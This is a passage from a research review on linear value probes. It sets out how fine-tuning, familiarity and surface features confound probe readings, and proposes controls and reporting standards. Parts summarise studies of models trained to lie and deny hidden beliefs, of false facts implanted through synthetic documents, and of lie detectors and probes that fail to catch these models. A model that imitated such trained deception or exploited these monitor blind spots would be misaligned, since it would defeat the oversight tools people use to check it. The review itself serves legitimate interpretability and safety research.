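They then used the model to translate δ into tokens. Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. For the cat-loving model, the relevant tokens included "cat" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of δ to the activations made the models write text that resembled their training data. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but not the results.

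Minder and colleagues explain the shift as overfitting. Every training example has the same subject, so a model can predict the examples better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Adding ordinary web text to the training data reduced the shift, even at a ratio of one sample to ten, although a small Llama model then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

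A shift that is the same for all text adds w · δ to a frozen probe's score for every option. This doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect any conclusion based on the scores themselves, such as a claim that the model now likes charities more in general. The shift may be smaller at the end of the text, where value probes usually take their activations, because Minder and colleagues found that later positions generally carried less information about the training.

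### Splitting the change in a frozen probe's score

The weights of a frozen probe stay the same, so any change in an option's score comes from the activations:

Δs = w · (h_after − h_before).

Suppose the activation changes for three reasons. The option's value changes by Δv along a direction d_v, its familiarity changes by Δf along a direction d_f, and a general shift g affects all text. Then

Δs = Δv (w · d_v) + Δf (w · d_f) + w · g.

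In the two-coordinate example, w · d_v is 2 and w · d_f is 0.625. Raising familiarity by 3, halfway from unfamiliar to familiar, adds 1.875 to the score, as much as raising value by 0.94.

Now suppose the lighthouse society has a value of −1, the local museum has a value of −0.5, and both start with a familiarity of −3. The developer trains the model on the society, which raises the society's familiarity by 3. A general shift also adds 0.5 to every score.

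| Charity | Score before | Change from value | Change from familiarity | General shift | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse society | −3.875 | 0 | +1.875 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Local museum | −2.875 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −2.375 |

The society's probe score rises above the museum's, although the model values both as much as before. Subtracting the museum's change from the society's removes the general shift, but the remaining difference of 1.875 is entirely due to familiarity.

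With a real model, the researcher sees only the total change in the probe's reading. The researcher can estimate the general shift from options that the training texts did not mention. Separating the effects of familiarity and value requires an independent measure of one of them, because one number cannot determine two unknowns. The directions for value and familiarity may also overlap, in which case part of the change belongs to both.

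### When the directions move

The formula assumes that the model still encodes value along the same direction after fine-tuning. If that direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a probe aligned with the old direction detects a fraction cos θ of any difference in value. At 35 degrees that is 82%, so a real change that should add 4 to the score would add about 3.3. At 90 degrees the probe would not detect the change at all.

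Moderate rotation need not make a frozen probe less accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model developed from the same base and to a reasoning model developed from that base by training on another model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed only slightly. The change was −0.011 to +0.027 on new types of prompt from the dataset used to fit the probes, and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. In the reasoning models, directions for properties unrelated to safety turned about as far, so the rotation was not specific to harmful requests.

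This case favours a frozen probe because a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so the right answers stay the same. A value probe must detect when the right answer has changed, which is harder. Surface cues also survive fine-tuning, along with everything else a frozen probe uses. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Frozen probes can also fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Correcting for rotation recovered about half of the lost performance, and a more general linear correction recovered all of it. The model therefore still encoded the information, but the old probes could no longer read it. If a frozen value probe stops predicting a model's choices, the model's preferences may not have changed.

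### How a refitted probe learns the new correlation

Refitting the probe after fine-tuning corrects for rotation of the value direction, because the new probe can find value wherever the model now encodes it. But the new probe also learns any link between preference and familiarity that the fine-tuning data created.

The logistic probe from the two-coordinate example shows the effect. Originally, 80% of the preferred options and 20% of the others are familiar. Suppose the fine-tuning texts are about options that the model already preferred, so that 95% of the preferred options are familiar afterwards. Nothing changes for the other options, and no preference changes. The best weight for familiarity, which was 0.46, is now

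[ln(0.95/0.20) − ln(0.05/0.80)] / 6 = 0.72,

while the weight for value is still 2. The probe's accuracy rises from 88.8% to 92.1%, although the value coordinate alone would score 84.1% both times. For preferred options that are still unfamiliar, accuracy falls from 62% to 35%. A researcher who looked only at the overall figures might conclude that fine-tuning had made the model's preferences clearer.

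The table compares the two kinds of probe for an option that starts out unfamiliar and not preferred. The frozen probe's numbers come from the two-coordinate example with the discriminant weights.

| What training changes | The model's choices | Frozen probe's score | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, from −1 to +1 | Shift towards the option | Rises by 4, or less if the value direction has turned | Learns the new ranking from the new choices |
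| Exposure, which raises familiarity by 3 | Stay the same, unless familiarity affects them | Rises by 1.875 | Gives familiarity more weight if the texts were mostly about preferred options, and less if they were mostly about the others |
| Both | Shift towards the option | Rises by 5.875 | May predict the new choices by detecting which options the texts mentioned |

When both change, nearly a third of the frozen probe's movement comes from exposure, so the direction of the movement is right but its size is misleading. The refitted probe has a different problem because its labels come from the fine-tuned model's choices. It will tend to agree with those choices whatever it detects, so the agreement adds little to what the researcher already knew from asking the model.

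### Probing implanted facts

A refitted probe is hard to interpret when training changes content and exposure together, as research on beliefs shows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each document, the model too often mentioned the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.

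A truth probe trained on the edited model's activations for ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. It did so less often for the most absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity.

The documents may have changed what the model believes, but they also made the implanted claims more likely as text. When a system prompt asserted the false fact, the probe also tended to classify it as true. Yet prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the fine-tuned ones mostly defended it. The probe therefore did not distinguish a lasting belief from a claim that the prompt had made temporarily likely.

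Slocum and colleagues also looked for a probe that could tell implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested each probe on a fact left out of its training data. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training cutoff.

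The implanted true facts prevent the probe from succeeding merely by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left these facts out, the probe detected false claims about earlier events more easily, as would be expected if it had begun to use traces of the documents as a sign of falsehood. One of their probes also responded to how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The researchers point out that a model may represent an implanted claim differently without disbelieving it.

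*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses frozen truth probes instead. It fits them to 1,600 statements on the unmodified model, then applies them to fine-tuned versions and measures how much their scores change. Because the probes are fitted before fine-tuning, they cannot learn to rely on traces of the new documents, but a change in likelihood or a rotation can still affect their scores.

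Refitted probes can also become less accurate without the model's behaviour getting worse. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned three models with six preference-learning methods and fitted new probes after each to separate chosen from rejected replies. KTO and GRPO made the replies easier to separate, and PPO and SimPO made little difference. Direct preference optimization and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen.

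Llama's average score on a conversation benchmark rose from 6.33 to 6.45 after direct preference optimization, so the probe's decline did not reflect worse answers. ORPO lowered the score to 2.12, and the probe's decline there may be part of general damage to the model. Direct preference optimization trains a model to give chosen replies more probability relative to rejected ones, so if the probes relied mainly on likelihood, it should have made their task easier. In any case, the labels record a judge's ratings, not the model's own preferences.

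### A fine-tuned sadist and eleven trained characters

Gilg and colleagues tested frozen value probes on fine-tuned models twice, and the results seem to conflict. In the first test, they trained Qwen-3.5-122B to behave as a sadist. Half of the 1,485 training examples came from a sadistic character, and the other half gave harmful medical and financial advice. The resulting model chose the harmful option 78% of the time. In the second test, they used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have traits such as humour, remorse or sycophancy.

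| | Sadist | Trained characters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen-3.5-122B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Persona prompt during the test | Yes | No |
| Layer | The same in both directions | The best of five for each character |
| Measure of success | Correlation with utilities | Correlation compared with a baseline |
| Result | −0.10 and +0.05 | Above the baseline for all 11 |

Each probe worked well on the model it was fitted to, with correlations of 0.94 for the default Qwen model and 0.71 for the sadist. But the default model's probe had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the default model's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created preferences that the model represents at least partly differently from its original ones.

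A general shift can't be the reason, because adding the same number to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, but several other explanations remain possible. The directions may have rotated, as in Tsatsos's models but much further. The sadist's utilities and activations also came from runs with a persona prompt, so the comparison mixes the effects of the prompt and the training. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that Gilg and colleagues cite for prompted personas come from Gemma, so the difference could also come from the model. Steering with the preference vector had also failed in Qwen.

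The meaning of −0.10 depends on how strongly the two sets of utilities disagree. The sadist's preferences between topics were roughly the reverse of the default model's. Suppose the correlation between their utilities was −0.6. A probe that still predicted the default utilities, with errors unrelated to the sadist's utilities, would have a correlation of about −0.56 with the sadist's utilities. In that case, −0.10 would mean that the probe had tracked a large part of the change.

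The baseline in the Llama test is the correlation between the original model's utilities and the character's, which allows for such disagreement. The probe improved most on this baseline for a version trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. That version's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, but 0.25 with the probe's scores. The test used no persona prompt, so the probe could not have succeeded by detecting what such a prompt favoured.

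This result has other explanations too. Choosing the best of five layers for each character gives the probe an advantage over the baseline. As with the prompted personas, the probe could beat the baseline by relying on a fixed property that both models favor. The character training may also have been light enough to leave the activations nearly unchanged, while the sadist's training changed them more.

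The two results may therefore not conflict. Applying the Llama baseline to Qwen would show whether the sadist probe failed or partly succeeded. A linear map fitted to both models' activations for neutral text could be used to correct for rotation, which would show whether the preference signal was lost or had only moved.

### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Even a refitted probe may not detect what fine-tuning has taught a model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They had trained each version to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. One believed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only cases in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief.

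They trained the detectors separately for each fine-tuned model, using lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell. The table shows median results for prompted lies and for lies that came from fine-tuning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
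|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was almost at chance. Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the cases.

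Each model had its own detectors, so the drop cannot be due to detectors fitted on outdated weights. To test whether fine-tuning was responsible, Cooney and colleagues instead gave the original models the instructions about the user's gender in a system prompt. The first probe and the classifier also did badly on these prompted lies, so fine-tuning may not be why they failed. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. A probe fitted to prompted preferences could likewise miss preferences that come from training, even if the researcher fits it on the fine-tuned model.

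A lie detector's failure is informative only if the model holds the belief it denies. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier studies had trained to lie and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they denied. The researchers tested their own models with tasks that use the belief indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb ending can depend on the speaker's gender. The versions trained from the two base models acted on the trained belief in 60% and 78% of such cases. Value probes need the same check. If a developer trains a model to prefer the lighthouse society and a probe shows no change, the probe has failed only if the model now chooses the society in situations that the training did not cover.

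## Building data and comparisons that separate preference from exposure

A researcher can choose options so that preference and exposure are not linked, or correct for the link afterwards. Baselines show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from exposure alone. Most of these methods work only for properties that the researcher has thought to measure, and some lower the accuracy of a good probe, so it helps to know what each one removes.

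### Matching the options

Matching makes the preferred and dispreferred options alike in familiarity, word frequency and length. The researcher measures these properties for every option, for example by the log-probability of the name, the average frequency of the words and the number of tokens. The researcher then keeps only options that have a counterpart with similar measurements and the opposite label.

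In the two-coordinate example, a set of 500 options would contain 200 familiar options that the model prefers, 50 familiar options that it doesn't, 50 unfamiliar options that it prefers and 200 unfamiliar options that it doesn't. Keeping 50 of each kind leaves 200 options in which familiarity doesn't predict preference, so a probe fitted to them gives familiarity no weight. The probe's accuracy on the original mixture falls from 88.4% to 84.1%, the accuracy from value alone, so an effective control can lower a probe's measured accuracy.

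Matching also discards 60% of the data here. The researcher could instead keep all 500 options and count each option in the two small groups four times. This gives about the precision of 320 equally weighted options.

The options in the small groups may be unusual. For example, a famous charity that the model ranks low may be famous for a scandal. After matching, a probe could do well by detecting scandals, and measures of familiarity would not detect this.

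Researchers often use a significance test to check that groups are matched, but this is a weak check. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) fitted probes for the kind of thinking a question demands, and treated question length as approximately balanced because the differences were not significant (p = 0.053). In a comparison of two groups of 100 options, that p-value would mean a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, and length alone would pick out the preferred option in 58% of random pairs. Reporting how well the matched properties still predict the labels is more informative.

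### Crossing preference with familiarity

In a crossed design, the researcher creates every combination of preference and familiarity instead of searching for existing examples. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) uses this idea to test what language models infer from a person's choices. It first gives a model up to 40 examples in which value and style go together. For example, a user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that puts justice first. The test then swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first.

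The nine models followed the value in 30% of trials on average, and every model was below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling the models to follow the value raised the average to 33%. The number of examples made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because both value and style predicted the choices perfectly in every example.

This design was used for predictions of someone else's choices, but it also suits value probes. A researcher would fit a probe on options where the model always prefers the familiar ones, then test it where the model always prefers the unfamiliar ones. In the two-coordinate example, discriminant analysis would rely on familiarity alone and get every test item wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a perfect link of this kind as a worst case. This test shows which property is easier to use, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary probe relies on that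 property.

Researchers should fit a probe meant for practical use on equal numbers of all four combinations and report its accuracy on each. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a test set of this kind for probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points.

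The same option can also appear with both labels, since a prompt like those used in preference reversal tests can make the model like an option in one example and dislike it in another. If the probe's training data include both examples, the option's familiarity, length and every other fixed property occur equally often with each label, including properties that nobody measured. The probe can still learn to detect what the prompt says about the option, so the test data should include prompts that describe someone else's tastes.

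### Baselines that use only the text

A surface-only baseline shows how much accuracy a researcher could get without activations. It needs the same labels and the same division into training and test data as the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026), which fitted probes for the authorship of a text, compared them with four baselines:

- sequences of two to four characters
- single words and word pairs
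- 14 surface statistics, including text length, sentence length and punctuation
- the average of the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before any processing

Tsatsos also included the number of characters alone, which needs no fitting.

How far a probe beats a baseline depends on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether misleading shortcuts in physics problems would affect a model. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). The baselines for a value probe should therefore include the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the name and to the description.

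Choosing the layer where the probe scores highest can also inflate its advantage over the baselines. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. If the probe's true accuracy is 70% at all 30 layers, and each estimate has an independent error of about 2 points, the best layer will appear to reach about 74%. The bias is smaller when neighbouring layers have similar errors, as they tend to. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids it.

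Static word vectors are a stronger test than word counts. They give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used them to re-examine probes that Gurnee and Tegmark fitted to Llama-2. Those probes predicted the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as evidence that the model contains the ingredients of a world model.

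Barenholtz fitted the same kind of regression to the average static vector of the words in each name. A second version used vectors for whole Wikipedia entities, so two places with the same name had different vectors. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for entities that had such a vector.

| Input to the regression | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
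| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Fixed associations between words therefore provide much of what looked like a map or a timeline. The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because each vector is already assigned to an entity, while Llama-2 has to identify the entity from its name. Llama-2 also located places much more precisely, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

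Avoiding certain words doesn't remove these associations. Barenholtz tested static vectors on stories about 12 emotions, written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion. The vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for guessing. A story about grief, for example, tends to use related words even if it never mentions "grief". Descriptions of good and bad outcomes probably have distinctive vocabularies too, so a value probe should have to outperform static vectors.

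A predictor can score well from group averages alone. On the full test set, a predictor given only each place's country reached an R² of at least 0.96, while Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with latitude within countries. The equivalent for a value probe is a predictor given only the average utility of each topic. To measure what a probe adds, the researcher can subtract the topic averages from both the predicted and the fitted utilities and correlate what is left. The pooled correlations that Gilg and colleagues report for topics left out of training don't separate differences between topics from differences within them.

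Like the text-encoder baseline, static vectors don't measure how often a name appeared in the probed model's training data, so a probe can outperform them by detecting familiarity.

### Control tasks with random labels

Control tasks address a different problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether probes for grammar found grammatical information in a model or simply memorised words. They gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word. They then calculated

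selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was barely more accurate on real parts of speech but could memorise far more, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

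Utilities are numbers rather than categories. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapted the method to such targets by shuffling them among the items ten times and calculating

error reduction = 1 − (error with real targets / average error with shuffled targets).

If the error is squared error and the probe can do no better on shuffled targets than predict their mean, this measure equals the share of variance explained, so it adds nothing to that usual figure.

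For value probes, a more useful control would give every name a random utility and test the probe on new descriptions of the same names. A good score would mean that the probe can recognise individual names. Its accuracy on real utilities could then come from memory if the training and test data share names. If every test option has a new name, the probe can't predict its random utility, so the control is of little use.

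Researchers disagree about what a high control score means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that turns the probing question into a prompt for the model. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, which suggests poor selectivity, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. A layer that makes words easy to identify will help a probe memorise their labels.

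Researchers still use control tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran them alongside probes that detect whether an activation from a model's written reasoning can lead the model to the right answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the probed property.

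That conclusion is too strong for value probes, because random labels have no link with familiarity. In the two-coordinate example, both probes would score 50% on random labels for new items. Selectivity would be 38.4 points for the confounded probe and 34.1 for the probe that reads only value, so the control would wrongly rank the confounded probe higher.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can also mislead. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation may contain exactly the information that the baseline lacks, yet score no higher on its own. They therefore give the baseline to both probes. If B stands for the baseline features and φ(X) for the activations, the gain is

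Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance on test data and the brackets join two sets of inputs. The zeros replace the activations in the second probe.

Suppose the activations in the two-coordinate example contained only the value coordinate, and B was familiarity. Value alone is right in 84.1% of cases and familiarity alone in 80%, so subtraction gives a gain of 4.1 points. The best linear combination of the two is right in 88.8% of cases, so the conditional gain over familiarity is 8.8 points, more than twice as much.

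Conditioning a probe on the input embeddings can change conclusions about where a model stores information. ELMo's second layer seemed to add less information about parts of speech than its first, 0.16 bits compared with 0.20. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the embeddings, the figures were 0.20 for the second layer and 0.22 for the first. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the embeddings already supplied.

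*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared a model that combined all the other predictors with one that also used activations. Adding activations raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137. The paper recommends comparing against fitted predictors on the same items by default, because this shows whether activations add enough to justify reading them.

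For a value probe, the baseline B should contain length, word frequency, text likelihood, name familiarity and a text encoder's vector. If adding the activations to B clearly improved prediction, that would show that they contain information about preference beyond these features. It would not show that the original probe uses that information, since the researcher fitted that probe without B. The combined probe can also use familiarity, from B, the activations or both.

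### Regressing out measured properties

To remove familiarity from the probe itself, a researcher can use regression. The obvious method is to predict each activation coordinate from measured familiarity, subtract the prediction, and fit and apply the probe to what remains. This can remove too much. In the two-coordinate example, familiarity predicts the value coordinate with a slope of 0.2, because most preferred items are familiar. The subtraction turns the familiarity coordinate into zero, but it also turns v into

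v − 0.2f.

A probe that uses this score penalises familiar items. Its accuracy on the original mixture is 71.3%, compared with 84.1% for the untouched value coordinate.

A better method is to remove familiarity from both the activations and the utilities, fit the weights to what remains, and apply those weights to the original activations. The score is then a multiple of v again. With a real model, the directions for value and familiarity may overlap, in which case the weights will still pick up some familiarity. The researcher can check for this by testing whether the score varies with familiarity among options of equal utility.

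When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that static vectors could predict linearly, R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Barenholtz used two checks to test whether this drop depended on what was removed. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions hardly changed R², and neither did repeating the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong entity. A study that regresses familiarity out of a value probe could run a similar check by shuffling the familiarity measurements among items.

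The correction also depends on how well familiarity is measured. Abdallah and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between Wikipedia page views and the log-probability that models give to names. If page views correlate equally well with a model's actual familiarity with those names, regressing them out leaves 1 − 0.70² = 51% of the variance in familiarity.

Even if a confound is measured perfectly, linear erasure removes only its linear traces. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, applied a method for erasing gender bias to BERT's word vectors. The accuracy of a linear probe for the bias dropped from 99.95% to 48.7%, but words with a similar bias still tended to be near one another. The correlation between a word's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601. The nonlinear traces may not matter for a linear value probe on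 the same data, but a later layer or a nonlinear probe could still use them.

### When the correction removes part of the preference

If familiarity causes some of the model's choices, a probe that ignores it will predict those choices less well. Suppose again that utility is u = q + 0.5f. A famous charity has q = 0.2 and f = 1, and an obscure one has q = 0.5 and f = −1. Their utilities are 0.7 and 0, so the model chooses the famous charity 76% of the time. Removing the effect of familiarity leaves scores of 0.2 and 0.5, so the probe wrongly predicts that the model will choose the obscure one.

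The corrected scores are still useful as estimates of what the model would prefer if both charities were equally familiar. But they don't measure its actual preference, and a paper that reports only these scores can hide a preference the model has.

*PRISM-X* (2026) shows a similar difficulty with human preferences. People consistently preferred models fine-tuned on preference data, but those models also wrote longer replies. Controlling for length made the effect of fine-tuning much smaller, though the advantage of personalised fine-tuning remained. The regression gives the same result whether people simply liked longer replies or liked them because they contained more useful information. In the second case, the correction removed part of a real improvement rather than a bias.

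The right weight for familiarity in a value probe can be nonzero. Suppose an experiment raises a charity's familiarity by 1 without changing anything else. If the fitted utility rises by 0.5, the probe's score should also rise by 0.5. If the score rises by 0.8, only the excess of 0.3 is an error. The researcher needs to measure familiarity's effect on utility in the model being probed, because *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* found that the effect of repetition differs between models, even in direction.

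### Three fine-tuned copies with equal exposure

A researcher can run such an experiment by fine-tuning three copies of the same model, each on a different set of texts about the lighthouse society. The first set gives reasons to support the society, the second gives reasons not to support it, and the third is neutral. The society's name appears equally often in each set, and the texts have the same length and layout.

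A language model can write these texts, as one did for most of the fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researcher could start from 2,000 outlines of news items and have the language model write three versions of each. For one outline, the society might repair a harbour light in time to save a crew, ignore the broken light, or publish the light's opening hours. Each fine-tuned copy would also train on the same unrelated web text, to limit the general shift in activations.

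Suppose a frozen probe's score for the society changes by +2.4, +0.6 and +1.5 in the three copies. These figures are relative to charities that the texts did not mention, so the general shift is already gone. Let e be the effect of exposure and p the effect of the change in preference. If the effects add, and the first two kinds of training are equally strong, then

towards: e + p = 2.4

against: e − p = 0.6

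neutral: e = 1.5.

Half the sum of the first two changes gives e = 1.5, which matches the neutral copy, and half their difference gives p = 0.9.

| Copy | Change in score | From exposure | From preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the society | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Trained against the society | +0.6 | +1.5 | −0.9 |
| Trained on neutral text | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

A researcher who compared the original model with only the first copy would overstate the change in preference by a factor of 2.7. One who compared it with only the second copy would conclude that the model's preference for the society had increased, when the training had reduced it.

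The researcher also has to ask each copy to choose between options again and refit the utilities relative to the same unmentioned charities. If the society's utility changes by +0.9, −0.9 and 0, the whole effect of exposure on the probe is an error. If the utility instead rises by 0.5 in the neutral copy, familiarity causes part of the preference, and only 1.0 of the 1.5 effect on the probe is an error.

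No published study seems to have made this comparison with value probes, so the design is a proposal. In the closest precedent, Gilg and colleagues applied a frozen probe to character-trained models and measured the models' utilities again, but they did not include copies trained on neutral text with the same names.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a control copy to study a model's answers rather than its activations. The original Qwen model complied with 13% of harmful requests, and a version fine-tuned on harmful examples complied with 38%. The control, fine-tuned without any harmful examples, refused 79%, leaving 21% that it did not refuse. At face value, fine-tuning itself accounts for 8 points of the 25-point increase, although the difference between 13% and 21% is within the noise.

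Neutral text can also change preferences. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that fine-tuning on neutral datasets changed how often models mentioned a target entity, though much less than fine-tuning on biased datasets did. The paper treats changes below a threshold as no change. In the three-copy design, the researcher should report even these small changes, because they may be the effect of exposure on choices.

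### When the effects do not add

The difference in probe score between two copies of the model with equal exposure measures the effect of the training texts' content, whether or not the effects of exposure and preference add. The researcher has to assume that they add when attributing 1.5 of the change in each copy to exposure, or when expecting the preference effect to be 0.9 at other levels of exposure.

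If the two kinds of preference training are equally strong, the three changes provide a check, because

(towards) + (against) − 2 × (neutral)

should be zero. It is zero here, since 2.4 + 0.6 − 3.0 = 0. If the second copy had changed by +1.2 instead, the result would be 0.6, which could have several causes:

- The training against the society was weaker. Its utility should then also have fallen by less than it rose in the first copy.
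- The critical texts made the society more familiar than the others did, perhaps because they contained more memorable facts. Comparing the log-probability of the name in the three copies would help to detect this.
- The value direction rotated more in one copy than in another, so the frozen probe picked up a different share of the change.

Sturgeon and colleagues show how to examine rotation. They applied a frozen truth probe and refitted ones to both the original model and versions fine-tuned to have 30 different personas. Fine-tuning lowered the average score by 0.351 on the frozen probe and by 0.289 on the refitted ones. The 0.062 difference is small relative to either change, so both kinds of probe lead to much the same conclusion. In the three-copy design, the researcher should fit the new probes only on options that the training texts don't mention. Otherwise, the probes could learn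 which options the texts were about.

A balanced result doesn't rule out every interaction, because the check would still give zero if exposure doubled the effect of preference training in both directions. To test for this, the researcher could train more copies on the same 500 favourable or critical texts, with or without 1,500 additional neutral ones. If the effects add, the difference between the favourable and critical copies will be the same with and without the neutral texts. The neutral texts might instead shrink the difference, since Du and colleagues found that context has less effect on well-known entities, and something similar could happen in training.

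A single option also provides weak evidence, and a copy trained only on praise may become more enthusiastic about everything. Rotating the roles among 30 charities addresses both problems:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charities 1–10 | Towards | Against | Neutral |
| Charities 11–20 | Neutral | Towards | Against |
| Charities 21–30 | Against | Neutral | Towards |

Across the copies, each charity still appears in all three kinds of training, and every copy gets the same mixture of praise, criticism and neutral text. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

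Preference training that hardly ever names the options would complement this design because it changes preferences with little exposure, as in the models that Parikh followed. The change extended beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller OLMo model gave pesto a probability of 5% before any instruction training, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after direct preference optimization. However, the researcher can't decide in advance which options will gain. Brands that the base model named more readily also had a weak tendency to gain less (correlations of −0.14 to −0.23), so the gains weren't independent of familiarity.

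### What to report

A paper that presents a value probe should report:

- whose choices supplied the labels, and whether the choices stayed the same when the order and wording changed
- how strongly length, word frequency, text likelihood and name familiarity predict preference in the option set
- the probe's accuracy where each of these properties agrees with preference, and where it disagrees
- the accuracy of surface-only, static-vector and text-encoder baselines on the same test options, and the conditional gain with an interval
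- the correlation within topics as well as across the whole set
- the results of a preference reversal test, compared item by item with the model's new choices
- the results with and without any statistical correction
- after fine-tuning, the change in choices next to the change in the probe's score, for options in the training texts, options outside them and a copy trained on neutral text
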